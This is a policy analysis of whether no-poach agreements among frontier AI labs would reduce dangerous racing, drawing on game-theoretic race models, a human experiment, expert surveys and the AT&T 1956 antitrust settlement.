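The senators wanted the agencies to scrutinise the deals and to block or reverse any that broke the law. They also quoted an FTC (2025) staff report on AI partnerships, which warned that such arrangements might lock in the dominance of large technology firms. The FTC had already opened an investigation of a similar deal between Microsoft and Inflection and made informal inquiries about Amazon's with another start-up, Adept. The Justice Department was examining Google's hiring of the founders of Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions.

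On 16 January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would review these deals. As of early December, no result of that review is publicly known. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in September, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes that inquiry as having a different subject.

In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that one of the deals, Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, counted as a merger under British law, although Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That may have been right, but a regulator that considers only a start-up's current strength will miss the small chance that it would have become a major competitor. That chance accounts for most of the price in the example of the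 founding team.

A stricter merger policy would not have helped Thinking Machines, because neither Meta nor OpenAI acquired any part of it. If agencies scrutinised only licensing deals, large companies might drop the licence and just hire the founders, leaving the start-up with nothing.

### Do buy-outs encourage people to start labs?

Defenders of these deals can reply that the prospect of one makes founding a lab more attractive. An investor might be considering putting $100 million into a new lab. If her stake has a 5% chance of being worth $1.5 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, her average return is $75 million and she should keep her money. If there is also a 30% chance that the lab fails to reach the frontier but she gets $120 million because a large company pays for its team and a licence, her average return rises to $111 million and the lab gets its funding.

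The prospect of such a deal would also make founders more willing to risk starting a lab. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion in its deal with Groq, three months after investors had valued the company at about $6.9 billion. Some of the labs founded because of this prospect may turn down an offer and grow into real competitors.

The argument is weaker for plain hiring. Tulloch, Zoph and Metz could all profit from moving, but the investors in Thinking Machines got nothing from Meta or OpenAI, and the company's fundraising failed. An investor who expects the same will pay less for a stake in the next lab or insist that the founders' shares vest more slowly. However, investors were ready to give Thinking Machines another $5 billion even after it had lost half its co-founders. The risk of a raid has evidently not deterred them from backing famous scientists, though it may deter them from backing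 less well-known people.

Even a well-paid buy-out can leave a start-up's other employees and its customers worse off. Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026, two years after Google hired its founders, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users had also hurt the company, so the loss of its founders was at most part of the cause.

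Buy-outs could therefore lead to more new labs but leave fewer of them independent, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Free hiring doesn't guarantee a competitive field, but it is better for new labs than an enforceable non-compete clause, which can stop a founder before she has raised any money. An incumbent has to pay for each buy-out, and the people it hires may soon leave. If enough of them start new labs, the incumbent will have spent a lot to delay competition only briefly.

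### A one-way rule

A government could try to stop large labs from hiring researchers away from small ones while leaving researchers free to join or found a small lab. The strictest version of such a rule would bar large labs from hiring anyone from a small lab, but would still let them recruit from each other. Meta could have hired researchers from OpenAI in 2025, as it did, but it could not have hired Tulloch from Thinking Machines.

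The rule would have to define a small lab. Valuation is a poor guide, since Thinking Machines is worth $40 billion but isn't near the frontier. Spending on computing power would be better, because it is more closely related to what a lab can build. The large labs also shouldn't write the rule themselves, since a promise to one another not to hire from start-ups would be a no-poach agreement, whatever its purpose.

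This protection would lower researchers' pay at small labs. Suppose a researcher is worth $6 million a year to her start-up and $10 million to a large lab. With open hiring, she moves to the large lab and, if they split the difference, earns $8 million. Under the strict rule, her best alternative might be another small lab that would pay $4 million, so she stays at the start-up for $5 million. She loses $3 million a year, and her start-up gains the kind of power over her that a pact would give the large labs over their own staff.

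A start-up researcher who couldn't move to a large lab would also lose access to the large labs' chips and models, which some kinds of safety research require. If she came to distrust her start-up's founders, she would have fewer places to go. It would be odd to defend researchers' freedom to leave OpenAI but deny it to those at Thinking Machines.

The strict rule might even discourage people from joining small labs. A researcher at OpenAI can try a start-up today knowing that she can probably return, as Metz did. If she could not go back to any large lab, she would stay unless a start-up offered much higher pay. If the rule also blocked reverse acqui-hires, investors would be more cautious unless they could still sell the whole company.

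Narrower rules would cost researchers less. A government could let the restriction lapse after a year, or as soon as the start-up closed or dismissed the researcher. It could also require the large lab to compensate the start-up, but the researcher would bear part of that cost through lower pay. In the example, a fee of $2 million a year would reduce her value to the large lab from $10 million to $8 million, and her pay there from $8 million to $7 million.

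A limit on group hiring looks more promising. It might bar a large lab from hiring more than one founder or senior researcher from the same small lab within six months. OpenAI could then have hired Zoph in January, but not Metz and Schoenholz with him. Metz and Schoenholz could still have continued their careers at the frontier by joining different large labs, though they would have lost the chance to move together and perhaps some bargaining power. The start-up would still have lost people, and the rule would not have protected it at all if three large labs had each hired one of the three.

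Agencies could combine this limit with merger review of deals that pair a licence with the hiring of a start-up's leaders. Ordinary researchers could move as freely as they do now. The burden would fall mainly on founders and senior staff, who would sometimes have to wait six months, choose a different lab or give up a very large payment.

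## Whether fewer labs would race less

The case for restraint assumes that labs would race less if there were fewer of them, and a smaller field would reduce the danger only if that is true. Researchers have built several mathematical models of the race, and in most of them adding competitors makes it more dangerous. But the leader's advantage over the next lab can matter more than the number of labs, and a hiring pact could widen or narrow that advantage.

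### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

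A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ, so winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

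s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. This matches the formula in Armstrong et al.

If the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 1, its safety level is 20% and the chance of disaster is 80%. At that level of e, the runner-up is hostile enough to give up every precaution to win, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If e were 0.5, the leader's safety level would rise to 40%.

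The number of teams affects the likely size of the lead. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On average, n such numbers divide the range into n + 1 equal gaps. The lead is the gap between the top two, so its average is 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, the average safety level is also 1/(n + 1).

| Labs | Average safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
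| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |

Going from three labs to two reduces the chance of disaster by about 8 percentage points, but going from five to four reduces it by only about 3. A pact that kept out one small competitor would do little to reduce the risk.

These percentages are not forecasts. They assume that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as having the highest possible skill. If capability ranged from 0 to 10 instead, so that skill mattered far more than dropping precautions, the chance of disaster would be 22% with five labs and 10% with two.

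### Why the lead matters more than the count

With e at 1, the winner's safety level is 5% if there are two labs 0.05 apart, but 30% if there are five labs and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The larger field is much safer because its leader can be more careful and still win.

The effect of a pact therefore depends on which labs it removes. Suppose five labs have capabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. If the pact removes the three weakest, the leader is still only 0.05 ahead and its safety level stays at 5%. If it removes only the runner-up, the lead grows to 0.30 and the safety level rises to 30%.

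The averages in the table don't reflect this difference, because they treat every lab as equally likely to be near the front. A barrier to entry mainly keeps out new labs, most of which start far behind. Excluding them makes the race safer only if one of them would have become the leader or a close second. Anthropic got that far, but few other new labs have. And if the excluded lab would have pulled well ahead, keeping it out would make the race closer and more dangerous.

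Better relations between labs could help as much as a smaller field. With five labs, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 raises average safety from 17% to 33%, about as much as removing three of the labs would. A hiring pact might improve relations a little by preventing raids like Meta's. But e also depends on what each lab thinks its rivals would do with a very powerful AI, and an agreement about hiring would hardly change that.

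### When labs know less about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors also analyze a version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If e is 1 and capabilities again range from 0 to 1, a team that reduces its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, so it loses 0.01/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 1/n.

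Average safety is then 50% with two labs and 20% with five, compared with 33% and 17% when everyone knows everything. Full knowledge lowers safety because a lab that knows it has a close rival has more reason to hurry.

In another version, each lab knows only its own capability. With the same settings, average safety is again 1/(n + 1). But when skill matters much more than haste, more labs can be safer. With capabilities between 0 and 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two labs and 0.5% with five. In this version only weak labs take risks, so the race is dangerous only when even the winner is weak, which is less likely with five labs than with two. The claim that fewer labs race less therefore fails under some conditions, even in the model its supporters are most likely to cite.

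Real labs fall between these extremes because they know only part of each other's capabilities. They can test rivals' public models but not the stronger ones kept in-house. A researcher who changes employer knows roughly how far her old lab had got, so a no-poach agreement would leave labs less informed. In this model, that would often make them safer. With two labs, enmity (e) at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 33% if neither lab knows the other's capability. However, open information can be safer when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

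### Would a pact widen the lead?

If most researchers who change labs leave the leader for labs that are behind, the know-how they take shrinks the leader's advantage, and in Armstrong's model a leader with a smaller advantage is less careful. A no-poach agreement would slow that loss of advantage. Meta's hiring of OpenAI researchers in 2025 is the kind of case that supporters of an agreement should cite.

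But researchers also move to the leading labs. Anthropic has been hiring many more people from OpenAI and DeepMind than it loses to them. If Anthropic is ahead, open hiring is widening its lead and a pact would stop that. If it is slightly behind, a pact would help the leader stay ahead. Nobody outside the labs can measure these gaps well, so anyone who proposes a pact to protect a careful leader would have to guess who the leader is.

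A pact would also make any lead last longer, which would give labs more reason to compete for one. Armstrong's model leaves this out because its teams cannot change their capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses a race in which labs create their own leads. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to research. More research gets the lab to very advanced AI sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's value.

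In Gan's model, labs slow down a lot if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead. Each lab also has to consider the whole danger its research creates, since its findings advance every lab. Job moves spread findings later and less completely than publication does, so they would slow the race much less. But a pact that stopped those moves would keep findings secret for longer and make research more rewarding.

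A lasting lead can therefore reduce the pressure on the lab that has it while driving the others to work harder for the next lead. The pressure might fall more if one lab were already far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to be close together, so a pact now would probably raise the value of getting ahead more than it would reassure any lab already in front.

### Removing a lab or slowing them all

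In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. An extra lab gives each of the others another rival to beat to the prize, and each lab takes account of a smaller share of the total danger. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it. The figures are useful for comparing policies within the model, but they are weak evidence of the actual danger.

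By that standard, removing a lab helps less than slowing all the labs down. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Keeping all three labs under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint value, lowers it by 69 points, to 6%. That limit is extreme, since it stretches the last stage of development from 18 months to 69. But even a limit that delayed development by only 12 months would reduce the risk to 47%, slightly lower than with two labs racing freely.

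Labs that trusted each other enough to keep a hiring pact could do more for safety by agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A hiring pact might be easier to enforce, because hiring is more visible than the use of chips, but that is a reason to develop ways of checking how labs use their chips.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger part of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to lose on average if anyone succeeds. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

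In these models, adding a serious competitor usually makes a race riskier. But they all assume this effect in some form, because each starts with firms that can gain by sacrificing safety for speed. They show that the second premise of the case for restraint is coherent, but they are not evidence that OpenAI would test its AI systems for longer if Meta dropped out.

### Could labs turn lower pay into more chips?

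A pact could speed up the race if labs spent the money they saved on computing power. The total a frontier lab pays its researchers isn't public, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. If a lab had 1,000 researchers earning an average of $4 million a year, which is probably too high, a pact that cut their pay by a sixth would save the lab about $670 million a year.

Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The saved pay would cover about 16 days of that contract. Anthropic also has much larger contracts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If they are spread over ten years, the company will spend $80 billion a year, and the saved pay would buy 0.8% more computing power.

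Extra computing power also has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a lab needs four times as much computing power to double the speed of its research. The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving one more percentage point of a lab's computing power into research shortens that period by about three days. The labs would therefore shorten it by less than three days even if they spent all the saved pay on research. If they acted as a single employer and cut pay from $4 million to $2.5 million, as in the earlier worst case, the period would shorten by about six days.

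The real effect would probably be smaller. Much of the saving would be in shares, which a lab can turn into cash for chips only by selling them to investors. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a few hundred million dollars would hardly change what it could buy. If its spending commitments run for less than ten years, it spends more each year and the saved pay matters even less.

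More money might not make the race more dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. But if there are few enough firms, it also lowers the risk of disaster, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. The danger that a pact would pay for more chips is therefore not the strongest argument against it.

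### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

A pact would make it harder for a lagging lab to catch up by hiring. That lab might give up or take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in this position.

They paired up volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more in that round. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they tied.

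Depending on the group, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all the money earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that chance. Losers did not face this risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted beforehand that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

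The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what a player would do. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that the player would choose it roughly doubled. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those ahead. When both had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter.

The result about falling behind is fragile. It is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). It also disappears after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, and running more tests on the same data makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance. The study's title gives this result more emphasis than the evidence supports.

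The finding that players respond to a rival's last move is better supported and more relevant to a pact. It suggests that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, and that care may too. A pact would affect that spread only if it removed a careless lab or made a careful one more visible. Every race in the experiment had two players, so it cannot show whether having fewer competitors is safer. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players were language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did.

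If lagging labs do take more risks, Armstrong's model understates the danger from them, because in that model only the winner can cause a disaster. A real lab in fourth place could release an unsafe system to try to catch up. Hiring experienced people from the leaders is a relatively safe way to catch up, and a pact would remove that option.

### Racing as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper treats the race as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

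Suppose two labs each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if neither is. If only one cuts corners, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 2. Whatever the other lab does, a lab gets 2 more by cutting corners, so both do it and end up with 4 each.

Now suppose a law imposes fines that reduce a lab's payoff for cheating when its rival is careful from 12 to 8. Each lab then does better by being careful if the other is careful too (10 instead of 8), but worse if the other cheats (2 instead of 4). A lab should be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. Askell and her co-authors identify five changes that make cooperation easier: more trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a careful lab whose rivals cheat, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone cheats.

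A hiring pact might reduce what a careful lab loses by delaying a model. Some of its researchers may leave for a rival that is still moving fast and whose shares are rising, and a no-hire agreement would prevent this. If the agreement raised the careful lab's result from 2 to 3, the lab would need to be only a third sure, instead of half sure, that the other would cooperate. This is a better argument for a pact than that it would keep the field small, because it holds even if the number of labs stays the same.

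But a pact would also protect careless labs, because staff who objected, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI, could not move to a competitor. If this protection raised the gain from cheating from 8 to 9, each lab would again have to be half sure that the other would not cheat. Which effect is larger depends on whether researchers are more likely to leave a lab because it is slow or because it is reckless. The available figures on job moves don't show why people moved.

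Askell and her co-authors point out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing in other ways. They argue that drug companies, which have good reasons to hurry, avoid a similar race to the bottom because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. The drug industry did not have to shrink to a few protected firms for these penalties to work.

A law or agreement that binds only one lab will not help much. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace of the common limit, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as if all three labs followed the limit. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone. A lab with this view might still slow down under a shared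 limit on pace, but a hiring pact contains no such limit.

### A bigger prize for the winner

A pact that kept out competitors would make winning more valuable, because the winner would share the market with fewer companies. Askell and her co-authors expect a race to be harder to restrain when winning is worth much more than losing. In Armstrong's model, a larger private prize has the same effect as more enmity. If the larger prize had the same effect as raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1, a leader who was 0.1 ahead would reduce its safety level from 20% to 10%.

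Gan's model roughly compares the effects of a larger prize and a smaller field. It measures the pressure to race by how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. The required reduction is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. These figures already account for the prize being a larger share of the total value at stake when there are fewer labs. If the prize were all of that value, the figure for two labs would rise to 8.0%, and they would race almost as hard as three labs do now.

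The comparison also suggests a more direct policy, which is to shrink the prize. With three labs, halving the prize's share of the total value lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one lab does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* starts from Armstrong's model and examines one way to do this, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Such a promise would leave researchers free to move and new labs free to form.

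### Rivals abroad

An American pact would not bind Chinese labs, which could keep the race close. Suppose the leading American lab has a capability of 0.90, the next American lab 0.85 and the best Chinese lab 0.80. With e at 1, removing the second American lab would raise the leader's safety level from 5% to 10%. Removing the leader's other American rivals too would not raise it further, because the Chinese lab would still be 0.10 behind.

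The pact might even reduce that lead. It would keep some researchers in jobs where they were less useful, which could slow the American leader but not its Chinese rival. Enmity is also likely to be higher between countries than between companies in the same city. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as players that keep accelerating even though a catastrophe would hurt both.

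Fear of foreign rivals could also lead governments to accept more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind.

Leonard Dung and a co-author reply in *Against racing to AGI* that this reasoning underestimates the risks of racing, overestimates what the winner would gain and neglects the alternatives. If they are right, foreign competition is a weaker reason to hurry than many officials believe. Foreign competition would still limit what a pact among American companies could achieve, because those companies would act on what they believe about China, even if they are wrong.

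### Races without a finish line

Armstrong's model ends when one team builds its AI. Real labs release a model, earn money from it and start on the next, and a lab that is behind one year may be ahead the next. Askell and her co-authors call this a perpetual race. Companies in such a race still have reason to hurry, especially when they are close together. Askell and her co-authors also cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to end with one company firmly in the lead, which then has less reason to trade safety for speed.

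*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms with no finish line. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

Two firms both race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome and they can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. When they hold back, a firm that is behind keeps going until it catches up, while the leader pauses to wait for its rival or for safety knowledge. A pact that reduced the field to two labs could therefore still leave them racing at full speed.

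Secrecy has a different effect in a continuing race than in Armstrong's model of a single race, where a lab that learns its rival is close has a reason to hurry. When the race continues, a lab that can see its rival has paused has a reason to pause too. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Labs learn something about each other's unreleased models by hiring each other's staff. A pact that stopped this hiring would make it harder for each lab to tell whether the others had slowed down, unless all of them let in outside inspectors.

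## Who could hold a few protected labs to account

Suppose a lab promises to test a new model for a month but releases it after a week. The lab is accountable if somebody can demand its reasons and penalize it when those reasons are poor. A journalist may get the reasons but can do little to punish the lab, while a customer who quietly cancels a subscription costs the lab some money, but the lab may never learn why. Customers, rival labs, staff and governments can each demand reasons and punish the lab to some extent, and a pact that blocked new labs and kept staff in place would affect all four groups.

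### Customers, rivals, staff and the state

A bank that can choose between several good models can refuse to buy from any lab that won't share its safety tests. Customers had this choice in November 2024. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) used a ranking based on users' votes to compare OpenAI's leading model with Anthropic's, which ranked fourth among the labs. OpenAI's model had only a 57.7% chance of giving the better answer, so a customer who disliked OpenAI's conduct would have lost little by switching.

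A hiring pact would not end this choice at once, because the existing labs would still compete for customers. But if one failed or fell behind, there might be no newcomer to replace it. In their 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek expect companies that face less competition to have less reason to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards. They also point out that a lab can cut off a business that has built its products on the lab's model. That risk would make customers with no other supplier careful about complaining.

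Customers are a weak check on the worst dangers even in an open market. A bank wants a model that works and keeps its data private. If the same model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the lab's customers.

Rival labs know enough to recognise a rushed test, and they can win customers and recruits by exposing it. Their complaints are self-interested, but outsiders can check them. A pact would give its members a reason to avoid public quarrels, since each would depend on the others to keep the agreement. Labs could go further and agree to evaluate one another's models leniently, according to Vipra and Korinek, who knew of no such collusion in 2023. A newcomer has more reason to criticise the leaders, because it wants their customers and has no agreement with them to protect.

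Staff know the most about a lab's conduct, and a pact would make it harder for them to leave over it. Reporters and regulators learn much of what they know about labs from people who have left, which is also how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements. If fewer people left, outsiders would know less about what to ask.

A pact would not reduce the state's formal powers to fine a lab or forbid a release, but it could make a government less willing to use them if it left only a few good labs. A government can order one of ten good labs to withdraw its model, because customers can move to another. But if there are only three, and hospitals, banks and the army rely on the one that broke the rules, withdrawing its model might do more harm than the offence did. Vipra and Korinek warn that much of the economy could come to depend on a single model. A fine avoids this problem, but it has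 to be large enough to deter a very rich company.

### Whether a few labs are easier to supervise

With customers, rivals and staff all less able to hold the labs to account, the public would depend mainly on government supervision. Supporters of a small field can reply that a few developers are easier to monitor than many, an argument Vipra and Korinek attribute to AI safety researchers. For example, if a government employs 60 people who can inspect a frontier lab, it can send 15 to each of four labs but only five to each of twelve.

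Vipra and Korinek also think that labs in a concentrated market may give more weight to the risks they create. If an accident with any lab's model frightened customers and cost the industry $10 billion in sales, a lab with half the market would lose $5 billion, while a lab with a tenth would lose $1 billion. The larger lab therefore has more reason to pay for prevention. It could also afford more safety work, because companies with few competitors can charge higher prices.

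Those profits could also pay for faster development. Vipra and Korinek expect that a few large labs would accumulate the money for more powerful models sooner than many small labs would, and that they might use their buying power to get chips and researchers on better terms. Higher profits would make the labs safer only if their leaders chose to spend the money on safety or someone made them.

The two economists conclude that governments should keep the market open to newcomers and hold the leading labs to strict standards, much as they do with electricity companies. They take the safety case for a small field seriously, but they still want researchers to be able to move freely. They recommend discouraging or forbidding non-compete clauses, and checking that rules on paid leave between jobs and on recruiting former colleagues don't unduly restrict competition.

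One of their reasons is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $1 billion a year, and a $100 million lobbying campaign would stop it. With four equal labs, each would lose $250 million a year, so any of them would gain by paying for the campaign alone. With twenty, each would lose $50 million a year, so several would have to agree to share the cost.

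Lobbying can also shape the rules that do pass. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the companies that use general-purpose AI instead of those that make it. Large companies may welcome some regulation, since complying often costs a small firm about as much as a large one. A lab's request for stricter rules is therefore poor evidence that the rules would restrain it.

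A supervisor also needs people who understand what they are inspecting. Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) warn in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that labs are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. People who remain outside the labs also work with older tools. Frazier and Chandar write that lab staff can use models months ahead of the public ones, and that for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, AI agents do 3.1 days' worth of work.

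A no-poach agreement could make this shortage worse. Labs that could not recruit from one another would have more reason to recruit from universities and government agencies. Lower pay at the labs would not help a regulator much, because the labs would still pay far more than any government agency could.

With few labs, the regulator's experts would also have few future employers. An inspector who upsets one lab out of twenty can still hope for a job at the others. If there are only three, and they cooperate, she may worry that a harsh report will end her chances of working at any of them. A government could reduce this problem by paying inspectors well and offering them a full career at the regulator, as some central banks do for their supervisors.

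### Could a better lab still displace a leader?

Supervisors will sometimes fail, and the consequences won't last as long if a bad lab can lose its place. A useful test for lock-in is therefore whether a better or safer lab could displace one of the leaders within a few years. If not, the leaders are locked in, even if they compete hard with each other.

Recent history suggests the market is still open. When Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. xAI, now SpaceXAI, reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024, about three years after its founders left OpenAI.

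*Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), an OECD policy brief, gives newer figures. The number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers with a model that offered the best performance at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically held that position for only a few months.

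This measure includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones, so some of the eight developers may be far from the frontier of capability, which is what matters for catastrophic risk. Changes in rank at the very top have mostly been among the same companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all among the top four labs in November 2024, and they lead now. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab have not joined them, but both are too new for that to show they can't.

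The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip. Leading labs may also give selected partners early access to their best models, which puts those partners' competitors at a disadvantage.

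By this test, the frontier was still open as of 2026, at least to a very rich entrant or a group of famous researchers. But Anthropic passed the test because its founders could leave OpenAI and start a competitor. An enforceable restraint on leaving would remove that route just as the cost of chips is making the others harder. There is less evidence that a lab could displace a leader by being safer. Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction, but their company also had to build models that customers preferred.

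### How experts rank racing and concentrated power

A pact is supposed to reduce racing but concentrate power further, so it matters whether racing or concentrated power is more dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They rated each risk's severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

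| | Competitive dynamics | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new measures | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with practical measures | 7% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics shared the highest severity score with two other risks, and power centralization came fourth. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

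The experts expected practical measures to cut the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it. If the experts are right, a pact would be a mistake, since it would worsen the harder problem to reduce one that governments could tackle in other ways.

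The numbers are too rough to settle the question. With no new measures, the uncertainty ranges for the two risks overlap almost completely. Saeri and colleagues described the practical measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. Their definition of power centralization also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it covers more than unaccountable labs. They did not ask the experts about hiring restraints.

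### AT&T's bargain with the government

In 1956 the US government let AT&T keep its dominant position but made it accept conditions. AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's facilities for long-distance telephone service and 85% of those for local service. Its local companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which used inventions from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. Together these companies were known as the Bell System.

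The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. But the military relied on Bell Labs for radar, secure communications and nuclear weapons work, and the Defense Department lobbied for AT&T. The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 the company offered to license its patents. The secretary of defense wrote to the attorney general that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

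The final settlement, a consent decree, was somewhat stricter than that offer. AT&T had to license all its existing patents for free, except to three large companies that already had agreements with it. It could charge reasonable fees for later patents. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications.

The decree opened up 7,820 patents, 1.3% of those in force in the United States. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The two groups continued to be cited equally often until 1954. Over the following years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the others, or by about 1,000 in total. The increase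 was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies.

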